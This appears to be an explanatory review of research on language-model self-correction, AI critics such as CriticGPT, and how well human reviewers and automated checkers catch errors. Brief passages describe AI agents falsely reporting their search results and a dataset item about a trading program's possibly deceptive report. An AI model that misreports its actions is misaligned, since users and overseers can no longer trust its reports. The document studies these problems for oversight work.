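A model's blind spot is the proportional drop in its rate of right answers when an error appears in its own text instead of the user's. If the rate falls from 80 percent to 20 percent, the blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75 percent. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4 percent.

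The blind spot seems to come mostly from training. The example answers used to train ordinary chat models are polished, and at least half of them contain no word such as "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction. In two large collections of training examples written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 to 170 such words. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the planted error, the blind spot shrank by 89 percent on average. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76 percent. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and some did slightly better with errors in their own text.

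A second-stage checker can avoid much of this problem because a developer can give it the finished answer as new input instead of as its own earlier reply. This fits with Song's finding that reviewing work in a new session worked slightly better than reviewing it a second time in the old conversation.

### Planted errors are easier to catch than natural ones

The 64.5 percent figure is for planted errors, which models could often correct when a user made them. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and had not corrected, then showed each model its own errors as if they came from someone else. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. They might have caught more with an explicit instruction to look for mistakes, which Tsui's example with the user's error does not include. Still, moving the text to a different position clearly doesn't solve most of the problem.

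In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in reasoning models. They inserted an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into a model's reasoning on school maths problems and let the model continue. In 55 to 78 percent of cases, models from the DeepSeek-R1 family finished their reasoning with the wrong result but still gave the right final answer. These models openly corrected the mistake in less than 6 percent of cases. The smaller Qwen3-4B recovered within its written reasoning much more often, in 43 percent of cases and in 82 percent on harder maths.

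This is another case of a model correcting a flaw without stating it. A simpler explanation is that the model ignores its reasoning and solves the problem again when it writes the final answer. Phan and colleagues tested this by hiding the original question at that stage, and the silent corrections still occurred.

The models rarely recovered from reasoning mistakes they made on their own. Phan and colleagues put the recovery rate at 1.9 percent or less, but this is a share of all problems, including those where the reasoning was right. Their figures imply that the final answer was correct in at most 11 percent of the cases with faulty reasoning, which is still far below the rate for planted mistakes.

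Plausibility probably explains part of the difference. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) describes a test in which a model saw wrong answers it had not written. It replaced 99 percent of the answers unrelated to the question, 93 percent of the easy wrong answers and 75 percent of the hard ones. A planted arithmetic slip is usually easy to reject, while a model's own mistake was already probable enough for the model to write it.

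*Verification Mirage* (2026) measured this effect directly for questions about medical images. All six models tested were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing its errors were. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher. If a model would accept an error from another model half the time, it would accept the same error from itself 70 to 90 percent of the time.

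### Why accurate models gain little from a second look

A model can be fairly good at repairing its errors and still lose accuracy, because it also spoils some correct answers. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) gives the relation:

change in accuracy = (1 − *A*) × *R* − *A* × *H*.

Here *A* is the accuracy of the first answers, *R* is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *H* is the share of correct answers it spoils. Suppose *R* is 40 percent and *H* is 3 percent for two models. Revision adds 14.2 points for the model that starts at 60 percent accuracy, but the one that starts at 95 percent loses 0.9 points because it has few errors to repair and many correct answers to spoil. At 95 percent accuracy, *R* has to be more than 19 times as large as *H* for revision to help.

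Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a reasoning model from Microsoft, scored slightly lower on GSM8K after revising its answers. It first answered 1,220 of 1,319 questions correctly. Revision corrected 27 of the 99 wrong answers but made 31 of the correct ones wrong, for a net loss of four. The result may not apply to the model at its best, because a length limit cut off its reasoning in about half of the first attempts.

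Zhang tested 29 open models in this way, including several reasoning models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K and in 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Some gains were large. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gained 11 points on the questions about cause and effect, where it corrected 40 percent of its errors and changed only 3 percent of its correct answers to wrong ones.

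The wording of the instruction also matters. Zhang tried five wordings with 11 models on the reading questions, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it the least. Wordings that pushed the model harder to change its answer turned more correct answers into wrong ones, and didn't fix enough wrong answers to make up for it.

A very cautious instruction has the opposite fault. In one run, the model OLMo-3-7B had to reply "keep" or "change" after reviewing each answer to a GSM8K problem. The system kept all 1,301 answers it could read, including 768 wrong ones. In 432 cases it did so by default, without an explicit "keep" from the model. Accuracy did not change, so the check could look harmless to anyone who didn't examine the individual verdicts.

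### Tasks on which self-checking works

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, ran five models, up to the level of Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks that differ in how easy it is to check an answer. One was SAT, the general form of the 3-SAT task that Saunders and colleagues had used. Finding values that satisfy the whole formula is hard, but checking a proposed solution only requires going through the clauses one by one. At the other extreme were multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The table gives the share of all answers that revision repaired or spoiled:

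| Model | SAT: repaired | SAT: spoiled | Expert questions: repaired | Expert questions: spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5% | 2.1% | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5% | 0.4% | 15.0% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6% | 0.4% | 15.5% | 8.5% |
| Gemini Pro (3 on SAT, 2.5 on expert questions) | 3.0% | 0.0% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

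On SAT problems, self-correction removed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 97 to 100 percent. This shows that a model can reliably find its own errors when it has explicit conditions to test. Checking SAT solutions doesn't require a language model, though, because a short program can do it perfectly.

On the expert questions, every model's score rose slightly, but the models appeared to be guessing again more than checking their answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 11 percent correctly at first, then abandoned about three-quarters of those answers. Its score rose only because it also replaced some of its many wrong answers with right ones.

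Stav and colleagues also looked at the separate parts of a broad reasoning test. Self-correction tended to help more on parts where other language models rated answers as easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65). The study did not compare self-correction with using the same computation for extra first attempts. That comparison had weakened the case for critiques in Saunders et al. and for debate between copies of a model in Huang et al. In the latter, a majority vote over nine GPT-3.5 answers reached 88.2 percent accuracy on GSM8K, while nine answers produced in a debate reached 83.0 percent.

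Mathematical proofs are harder to check than SAT solutions because each step needs judgement, and developers have built elaborate systems in which models check their own proofs. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a system in which publicly available models checked and revised their proofs, reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. When checking, the model is told to go through the proof step by step without repairing it, and to separate errors that break the argument from steps that merely lack justification. After an error that breaks the argument, it skips the steps that depend on it but still checks the independent parts.

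Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to find and fix faults in its own proofs before submitting them. A verifier rewarded for finding faults may start to invent them, so the training included a second check on whether the reported faults were real. Shao and colleagues report that this check greatly reduced the number of invented faults.

These systems use a lot of computation, and their success does not show that written feedback is essential. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes Nomos, a system that achieved top results on the 2025 Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students. Nomos wrote many solutions in parallel, scored them and consolidated the results, without using feedback to revise any of the solutions.

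## Do later experiments confirm that AI help makes people better at finding errors?

Later experiments only partly confirm that AI help makes people better at finding errors. OpenAI's next experiment, on computer code, again found that people report more flaws when a model has criticised the work first. Studies of whether people reach the right verdict have been less encouraging. In the largest, from October 2026, people with AI help corrected far fewer of the model's errors than people without it, although their overall accuracy barely changed.

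### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

CriticGPT is a version of GPT-4 that McAleese and colleagues trained in 2024 to write critiques of code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into Python code that ChatGPT had written, so that they would know where the errors were. In one example, ChatGPT's function returned a list of *n* separate empty lists. The edited version returned a list containing the same empty list *n* times, so changing one entry changed them all. Contractors then described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also had to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the team did not strictly enforce this.

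Unlike the model in Saunders et al., CriticGPT learned by reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind ChatGPT:

1. A model wrote several critiques of each piece of code.
2. The contractor who had inserted the bug ranked them and marked which ones named it.
3. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict these rankings.
4. CriticGPT wrote new critiques and adjusted towards those that the reward model scored highly.

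In use, a search procedure generates 28 critiques and keeps the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + *λ* × (number of passages criticised).

A larger *λ* favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones. At the standard setting, critiques comment on an average of four passages.

### People with CriticGPT, and each alone

The human reviewers came from the group that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews, and secondarily because they had gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries.

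In the combined condition, reviewers started with a form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often edited them or added their own. Reviewers working with CriticGPT missed severe problems much less often than people working alone, but no less often than CriticGPT alone. They invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT but more than unaided people. So the reviewers helped mainly by removing bad comments, not by finding more errors.

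In one sample, the code was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", but it only checked that the file's path began with those characters, so files in a folder called "/safedir2" would also pass. CriticGPT found this security flaw. It also flagged the function for opening files only for reading, although the task had not asked for anything more. A careful reviewer would keep the first comment and delete the second. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that reviewers sometimes make mistakes after seeing invented bugs.

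Other contractors preferred the team's critique to an unaided person's in 60.4 percent of comparisons involving bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. The paper gives a 69 percent confidence interval of 58.0 to 62.8 percent. A conventional 95 percent interval would be wider, from about 56 to 65 percent, but still above half.

CriticGPT also criticised answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24 percent of cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6 percent of such answers. That check was not limited to answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, so some of the difference reflects CriticGPT's choice of answers rather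 than better judgement by the reviewer. The paper also doesn't establish how many of the lower ratings were deserved.

Critiques did not clearly help when the task was to choose the correct answer. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem passed the automatic tests, without running any code. An early critic's comments made no significant difference. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage, because they had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs but gave the critic only one attempt at each. Saunders and colleagues found a similar result when reviewers compared answers.

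### From CriticGPT to everyday code review

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice", and they describe its successor at OpenAI. The new reviewer can read the whole code base and run code, and it reports fewer doubtful problems so that developers don't start ignoring it. It checks every proposed code change at OpenAI, and developers alter their code after 52.7 percent of its comments. That suggests many comments are useful, but it doesn't show how many of the bugs developers would have found without the reviewer.

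Automatic reviewers have since improved quickly. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on bugs that people had confirmed in real software. The best reviewer caught 71.9 percent of the bugs within its first five comments, up from 47.7 percent for the best model five months earlier. The reviewers worked alone in this test, so it doesn't show how much they help a person.

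The closest test of this question used an older model, GPT-4. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 experienced developers review small programs containing 48 planted issues. Some developers started from nothing, some from a review by GPT-4, and some from a review listing every planted issue, which the researchers had written but presented as automatically generated.

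| | No review supplied | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines of code commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

GPT-4's reviews already contained 42 percent of the planted issues on average. Developers kept 89 percent of the issues GPT-4 raised but found few other planted ones, because they mostly looked at the places it had flagged. Their reviews were longer, and the extra issues were mainly minor.

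The experiment had only 24 reviews in each condition, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The differences in time were not statistically significant. A current model would probably supply a better starting review. Developers passed on almost everything in a complete list (last column), which suggests that they would then report more, but not that they would find what the model had missed.

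### A larger experiment with suggested answers

Shi and colleagues tested a different kind of help on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The items include questions about cultural customs, possibly dangerous plans for a household robot, and possibly deceptive messages from AI systems. The researchers recruited 416 raters online, who made 35,613 judgements. Three people answered each item without help, three with one kind of help and three with another. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the group's answer.

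For the first kind of help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested up to three possible answers with a short reason for each. People saw these suggestions in random order and were not shown the model's confidence in them. For the second, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into parts, answered the parts where its confidence was high and left the rest to the person. On the cultural questions it answered 96 percent of the parts, so people were mostly reviewing its work.

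| | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Pre-filled parts (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy, unaided | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Overall accuracy, with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Where the model was wrong, unaided | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Where the model was wrong, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Change where the model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

The overall figures hide the loss because they combine two opposite changes. If the model is right on a share *a* of the items, people's overall accuracy is

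*a* × *q*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *q*₀,

where *q*₁ is their accuracy on items the model gets right and *q*₀ is their accuracy on items it gets wrong. Sonnet was right on 65.3 percent of items. The change with candidate answers was therefore 0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1, or about −0.8 points. In numbers of items, people gained about 190 right answers where Sonnet was right and lost about 220 where it was wrong. With Gemini's help, the gains outweighed the losses and overall accuracy rose by 2 points.

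For oversight, these gains and losses matter more on the second group of items, where Sonnet is wrong and only the person can supply the right answer. On the first group, anyone who has Sonnet's answer already has the right one. Someone who copied Sonnet every time would score 65.3 percent, better than the unaided groups, without correcting any errors.

### How much people can add

Unaided people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 percent of all items, and the reverse was true on 15.5 percent. Always picking whichever was right would give 78.0 percent accuracy, well above either alone. The correlation between whether a person was right and whether a model was right was 0.41, lower than the 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. A correlation of 0 would mean that knowing whether one was right doesn't help predict whether the other was, and 1 would mean that they are always right or wrong together.

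A correlation of 0.41 still means that people and Sonnet often erred on the same items. If their errors had been unrelated, people would have been right on 62.5 percent of the items Sonnet got wrong, or 21.7 percent of all items. Without Sonnet's suggestions, people were right where Sonnet was wrong on only 12.7 percent of all items, and this fell to about 7 percent when they saw the suggestions.

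One item shows how AI help can lead people away from the correct answer. A trading program bought shares after tips from an insider, then sent its manager a report that mentioned the tips. The dataset classes the report as honest because it disclosed them, and all three unaided people agreed. Sonnet's suggestions included both verdicts, but its argument for deception was stronger. All three people who saw the suggestions followed that argument and called the report deceptive, though they were less confident on average than the unaided group.

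People often didn't choose the right answer even when it was among the suggestions. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, only 11 percent of people who picked a suggestion chose the right one in the deception dataset, and 16 percent did in a dataset about which of two replies a user preferred.

### How firm is the result?

Shi and colleagues call their comparisons observational. They ran each condition as a separate study, and their records don't show that they assigned people to conditions at random. This matters most where few people took part. On the dangerous robot plans, accuracy was 89.7 percent without help, 81.2 percent with candidate answers and 84.9 percent with pre-filled parts. But only 11 people gave the unaided answers in the robot dataset, so a few unusually careful people could explain part of the gap.

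The assistants also had no web search, while the models used for comparison had it on the cultural questions and on a set of factual questions called FACTS, which together make up 39 percent of the items. "Where the model was wrong" therefore refers to a separate answer from the model, which could differ from the advice people saw. On FACTS, candidate answers lowered people's accuracy by 26.3 points, and an assistant with search might well have lowered it less.

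These problems make the size of the effect uncertain, but they probably don't explain the whole effect. When the team gave each dataset equal weight and looked at individuals instead of groups, accuracy where the model was wrong still fell by 12.6 points with candidate answers and by 10.8 with pre-filled parts.

An earlier experiment found less harm. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions where it had low confidence. Accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could have been due to chance. People tended to fixate on the first suggestion even when the second was correct. So suggestions don't always make people worse at correcting a model, but there is little evidence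 that they make people better at it.

### Why critiques may help where suggested answers do not

The conflict with Saunders et al. is smaller than it first appears, because a critique is a different kind of help from a suggested answer or a pre-filled part. A critique points to a passage that may be wrong, and the reviewer can check it and decide. A suggested answer gives the reviewer a conclusion to adopt, and a pre-filled part settles a step before the reviewer has thought about it. A reviewer may still find an error that a critique misses, but one who accepts a suggested answer also accepts any error in it.

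The experiments also used different measures. Saunders and colleagues counted flaws, while Shi and colleagues counted correct verdicts and reported separately on cases where the model was wrong. Saunders and colleagues did not separate such cases in their main result, so their reviewers may also have missed more of the flaws that the model missed. This seems to have happened to the developers in Tufano's experiment, who received critiques rather than suggested answers.

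The best evidence that the form of help matters comes from *Human-AI Complementarity*, a set of experiments at Google DeepMind in which people checked sentences written by Gemini. A fact-checking model supplied different amounts of information to different groups. On 280 sentences where the model had low confidence, the results were:

| What people saw | Accuracy where the model was right | Accuracy where the model was wrong |
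|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Those plus the model's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than without help |

Only the quotations helped raters when the model was right without hurting them when it was wrong. But in a later round, when the raters had more practice, quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the model's full output with its confidence made them less accurate than they were without help.

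No study here compares critiques directly with suggested answers on the same items, so this explanation remains plausible rather than proven.

### What to give a reviewer along with a flag

For the refund message, this evidence supports showing an employee the policy text rather than only a probability of error. A probability alone may encourage the employee to agree with the checker. Critiques that quote the source are a reasonable compromise, since they explain the problem and let the reader check the explanation against the quoted text.

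The reviewer's main job is to overrule the checker when it is wrong. In the earlier example, 90 of the 170 flags were false, and a reviewer who upheld every flag would add nothing. A developer can test whether reviewers are too quick to uphold flags by including some known to be false, then measuring separately how often reviewers uphold correct flags and how often they reject false ones. A single accuracy figure could hide a problem, as it did in Shi's experiment.

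Experts also have difficulty finding errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's verdicts on teaching videos, and some of the verdicts contained planted errors. The experts caught 44 percent of the errors and wrongly rejected 10 percent of the correct verdicts. They often noticed that a verdict was wrong without changing their own rating of the video. Asking reviewers separately whether they agree with an automatic checker's flag may therefore help, because it would record their doubts.

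People could also judge an answer before they see the checker's flag. Tufano and colleagues recommend this order for code, and Shi and colleagues suggest testing it. It would protect the reviewer's independent judgement but lose most of the time a checker is supposed to save, so it suits a court filing better than 10,000 customer messages a day.

Many systems instead send people only the cases in which the checker is unsure. In the DeepMind experiments, the model alone was right on 87.7 percent of sentences. Handing the uncertain ones to people raised this to 89.3 percent, or 91.3 percent when they also saw the quotations. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and forms of help. Even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the people or the model alone, whichever was better.

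Confidence-based selection also keeps the checker's most confident mistakes away from the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee. Reviewers could find some of those mistakes if their queue also included a random sample of passed answers, without marking which ones the checker had flagged.

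## Which kinds of errors do checkers catch, and which do they miss?

Checkers are best at catching wrong statements that they can compare with something, such as a source, a calculation or a well-known fact. They are much worse at noticing omissions. They also struggle to find errors in the records of AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task in steps using tools such as a search engine or a database.

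### Nine kinds of error

The table gives an example of each kind of error and shows what a checker needs to find it. The television and flight examples come from Qiu, Liu and colleagues' *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026).

| Kind of error | Example | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction of a source | The policy allows returns for 30 days and the answer gives 60 | The passage of the policy that gives the limit |
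| Unsupported addition | The answer gives a deadline for returning a deposit, but the lease has none | The whole lease |
| False fact with no source at hand | "Samsung's televisions run on webOS" (they run on Tizen) | The fact itself, from training or a search |
| Arithmetic or logical slip | "Three tickets at £12 come to £38" | A fresh calculation, ideally by a program |
| Internal inconsistency | A report has 412 participants on page 1 and 421 on page 9 | Both pages at once |
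| Code defect | A function crashes when the list is empty | The task description and a way to run the code on an empty list |
| Invented or altered citation | A real paper cited for the opposite of its conclusion | A catalogue to show that the paper exists, and its text to show what it concludes |
| Omission | The answer leaves out that returns need a receipt | The policy, and an idea of what a complete answer contains |
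| False report by an agent | An agent searches for flights to Berlin, then tells the user it has found one to Paris | The log of the search |

Whether an error counts as a contradiction of a source or a false fact depends partly on what the checker is given. A checker that has the policy can compare "60 days" against it, but a model without the policy is unlikely to have learned its terms in training. A developer can therefore make more errors detectable by supplying a document or a tool, without changing the model.

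Unsupported additions take more reading to catch than contradictions. A single passage can contradict a statement, but a checker has to search the whole source to establish that nothing supports it. If the checker receives only part of the source, it may flag a statement that another part supports.

To catch an agent's false report of a search, a checker should use a log from the software that ran the search, because the agent may repeat the same error in its own notes.

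### Errors that need outside evidence

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured how much tools help with particular kinds of error. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent research papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and ran twelve reviewing systems on them. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant. The blatant ones included a cited conclusion that had been reversed, percentages that added up to more than 100, and an abstract that contradicted the rest of the paper.

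The table shows the share of errors in the astrophysics papers that each of four systems found, using essentially the same long instructions. Claude Code is an agent that can run programs and download papers, and here it uses the same Claude model as the previous column. Skepthical, which the researchers built, combines several companies' models, always reads the cited papers, and uses programs to check numbers and formulas.

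| Kind of error | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | Skepthical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 18% | 21% | 27% | 47% |
| Numbers | 80% | 79% | 91% | 80% |
| Mathematics | 76% | 55% | 71% | 74% |
| General (contradictions, typos and others) | 73% | 58% | 56% | 82% |

Being able to run programs helped Claude catch errors in numbers and mathematics, which a short script can confirm, but it helped little with citations. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did, according to its logs. Skepthical found many more citation errors because it is designed to always read the cited papers.

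Reading the cited work gave no advantage in the machine-learning papers. GPT-5.5 found 58 percent of the citation errors there without opening any cited papers, while Skepthical, which does read them, found 53 percent. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models know that literature better. The errors were also easier to spot from general knowledge. They counted 14 of 45 citation errors of this type in machine learning, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, and 4 of 45 in astrophysics. A developer checking citations in a less familiar field, such as local case law, should probably require the checker to retrieve the cited sources.

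The instructions mattered as much as the tools. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, Claude Code wrote no scripts and found 29 percent of all the astrophysics errors, compared with 61 percent under the long instructions.

### One hundred errors in psychology papers

The clearest evidence about omissions comes from *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026). Litvak first listed 62 types of error, from statistical mistakes to unjustified causal claims, and worked with Claude to create examples. Litvak then planted ten errors in each of ten openly available psychology papers.

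The models found nearly every error in the first set, so Litvak made the test harder by deleting text as well as altering it. In one paper, Litvak deleted the description of a statistical transformation that the analysis required, and in another, the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

General-purpose models and two commercial review tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3, then reviewed the papers. A language model compared their comments with the list of planted errors to determine which errors each system had found.

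| System | Errors caught (of 100) | Comments made |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 278 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 |
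| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 |

The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak warns against giving small gaps much weight, because a difference of a few errors in 100 could easily be chance. Running the same general-purpose model three times found no additional errors.

Systems that made more comments generally caught more errors. The best one made about 51 comments per paper, most of them unrelated to any planted error. Litvak did not assess whether these comments identified real flaws in the original papers, so the test gives a detection rate but no false alarm rate, and a system could improve its score just by making more comments.

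All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. For example, Litvak removed from one paper the details of its preregistration (a public record of the study plan made in advance) and a statement that the paper reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the ones that worked. Litvak argues that a careful reviewer would ask about the missing information.

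This result is suggestive, but it rests on very few cases. Litvak does not report how many of the 100 errors were deletions, so readers can't calculate what share of deletions the systems missed. The test also probably exaggerates the contrast between deletions and other errors, because Litvak introduced the deletions to defeat the models. It's debatable whether a missing disclosure is an error in the same sense as a wrong number, since many honest papers lack one and the edited paper would look ordinary.

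In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) got a similar overall figure in other fields. Their best system caught 71.6 percent of the errors planted in 24 papers on subjects from econometrics to genomics. It was GPT-5.5 running inside OpenAIReview, an open-source program from a University of Chicago laboratory, not OpenAI. The program reviews a paper one passage at a time, with a running summary of the definitions and claims so far.

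The 71 and 71.6 percent figures match partly by coincidence, since the two tests contain different errors. Nguyen's errors were alterations to the text rather than deletions, except for proofs with a missing case. The system caught 85 percent of the flaws in experimental design or analysis, 83 percent of the false claims and 70 percent of the faulty arguments, but only 47 percent of small changes to formulas, such as a flipped sign or a wrong index.

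That last figure is surprising, because a reader can often spot such a change within a single equation. It may be low partly because Nguyen and colleagues ran the models without their reasoning mode, which probably hurts most when the checker has to redo a calculation. Some of the "missed" errors may also not have been errors. When the team inspected 40 planted errors by hand, they judged only 33 clearly valid, and the doubtful ones were mostly changed numbers and empirical claims. In Zubeldia's test, GPT-5.5 found 76 percent of the mathematical errors in astrophysics and 91 percent in machine learning, so the low figure is not a general limit.

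### Why missing text is hard to notice

Models can fail to notice missing text even when they have the original. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, then asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. A simple program can do this perfectly by comparing the two versions line by line. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached an average F1 of 71, and no model scored above 40 on the code.

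The three models tested detected inserted text far more easily than deleted text. When the researchers added lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, the models scored at least 86 on the code, compared with between 29 and 36 for deletions.

Fu and colleagues suggest that deleted lines are harder to detect than inserted ones because of attention, the mechanism most language models use to find relevant information in their input. Each token in the input has a set of numbers called a key. The model compares a query with all the keys and draws mostly on the tokens whose keys match best. An inserted line has tokens, and therefore keys, that a query can match, but a deleted line has none.

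To test this idea, researchers put a "missing line" marker in each gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the code rose from 36 to 65. This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also show the number and location of the gaps, which would help any reader.

Newer models would very likely do better on these tasks, but the weakness remains. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine recent models on photographs edited to remove an essential part of an object. The models noticed that the part was missing only about half the time, while people noticed 98 percent of the time.

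The systems in Litvak's test had a harder job than those in AbsenceBench because they saw only the edited paper. Checkers in practice are often in the same position. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes the problem in AI-written clinical notes, where a judge can quote a wrong dose but has nothing to quote when the note leaves out an allergy. A verification panel upheld only 6 percent of the possible omissions it reviewed, compared with 32 percent of the possible wrong doses.

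Telling a checker to look harder for omissions can lead it to guess. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) gave models lists of acceptable answers and asked them to find what was missing. When two answers were missing, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters recovered them only 10 to 15 percent of the time. When the list was complete, they still proposed about one addition. GPT-5.1 added entries more readily but was no better at finding the missing ones.

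By contrast, most of the model's critiques in the 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues were about missing content, but the task differed from Litvak's in two ways. First, the model and the reviewer both had the source passage and a question about it, so they could check whether the short summary included the passage's relevant details. Second, any missing relevant detail counted, so a critic could make many valid complaints and still overlook the one omission that mattered. In Litvak's test, the system had to notice one particular gap without an original text to compare against.

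The most promising remedy is a list of requirements, like the one that would catch the shop's missing receipt rule. For a clinical note, the list might include the patient's allergies, current drugs and follow-up date. In the work on clinical notes, an automatic search for better judge instructions found this approach on its own, and its best prompt included a list of items.

A checklist only covers the omissions its author thought of. A standard checklist for psychology papers would probably have caught the missing disclosures, but it might not have caught the missing explanation of how the researchers calculated their measure unless it had an entry for that.

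### Detecting, locating and correcting an error

A checker that only flags answers has to detect whether something is wrong, but one that also rewrites them has to find the wrong words and supply the right ones. Qiu and colleagues tested these abilities separately in 14 models, in English and Chinese. For the text part of their benchmark, HaluCheck, they changed facts in Wikipedia passages and in answers to factual questions. The models were given no source, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training.

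The table shows results for six of the models. Half of the items contained an error, so guessing would give 50 percent in the columns for correct verdicts. The corrections column covers only errors the model had located.

| Model | Text: correct verdict | Text: locating the error (F1) | Text: corrected, if located | Agent records, English: correct verdict | Agent records, Chinese: correct verdict |
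|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 73 | 86% | 72% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82% | 60 | 73% | 72% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72% | 47 | 65% | 66% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71% | 43 | 64% | 72% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64% | 25 | 40% | 71% | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54% | 25 | 15% | 67% | 55% |

*(Text columns are for English.)*

If we treat the locating score as a rough estimate of the share of errors located, Gemini 3.1 Pro located and corrected about 63 percent of the errors (0.73 × 0.86), and GPT-5.4 about 27 percent. So a model that flags errors passably can be a poor choice for rewriting the text without a source.

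The scores for correct verdicts also depend on a rule about doubt. A model could answer "uncertain", which earned half a point. GPT-5 Mini did so on 56 percent of the English texts and scored 65 percent overall, below GPT-5.4. But when GPT-5 Mini gave a definite verdict, it was right about 84 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for GPT-5.4:

(0.653 − 0.5 × 0.556) / (1 − 0.556) = 0.84.

A developer who can send the uncertain cases to a person might therefore prefer the model with the lower score.

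Adding web search made the five Qwen3 models that Qiu and colleagues tested better at detecting, locating and correcting errors, and it generally helped more than letting the models reason at length. Weaker models with search could still do worse than the best models without it.

### Why agent records are harder

For the other part of the benchmark, Qiu and colleagues took real records of agents at work and changed one step in each, then adjusted the later steps to fit. They made three kinds of change:

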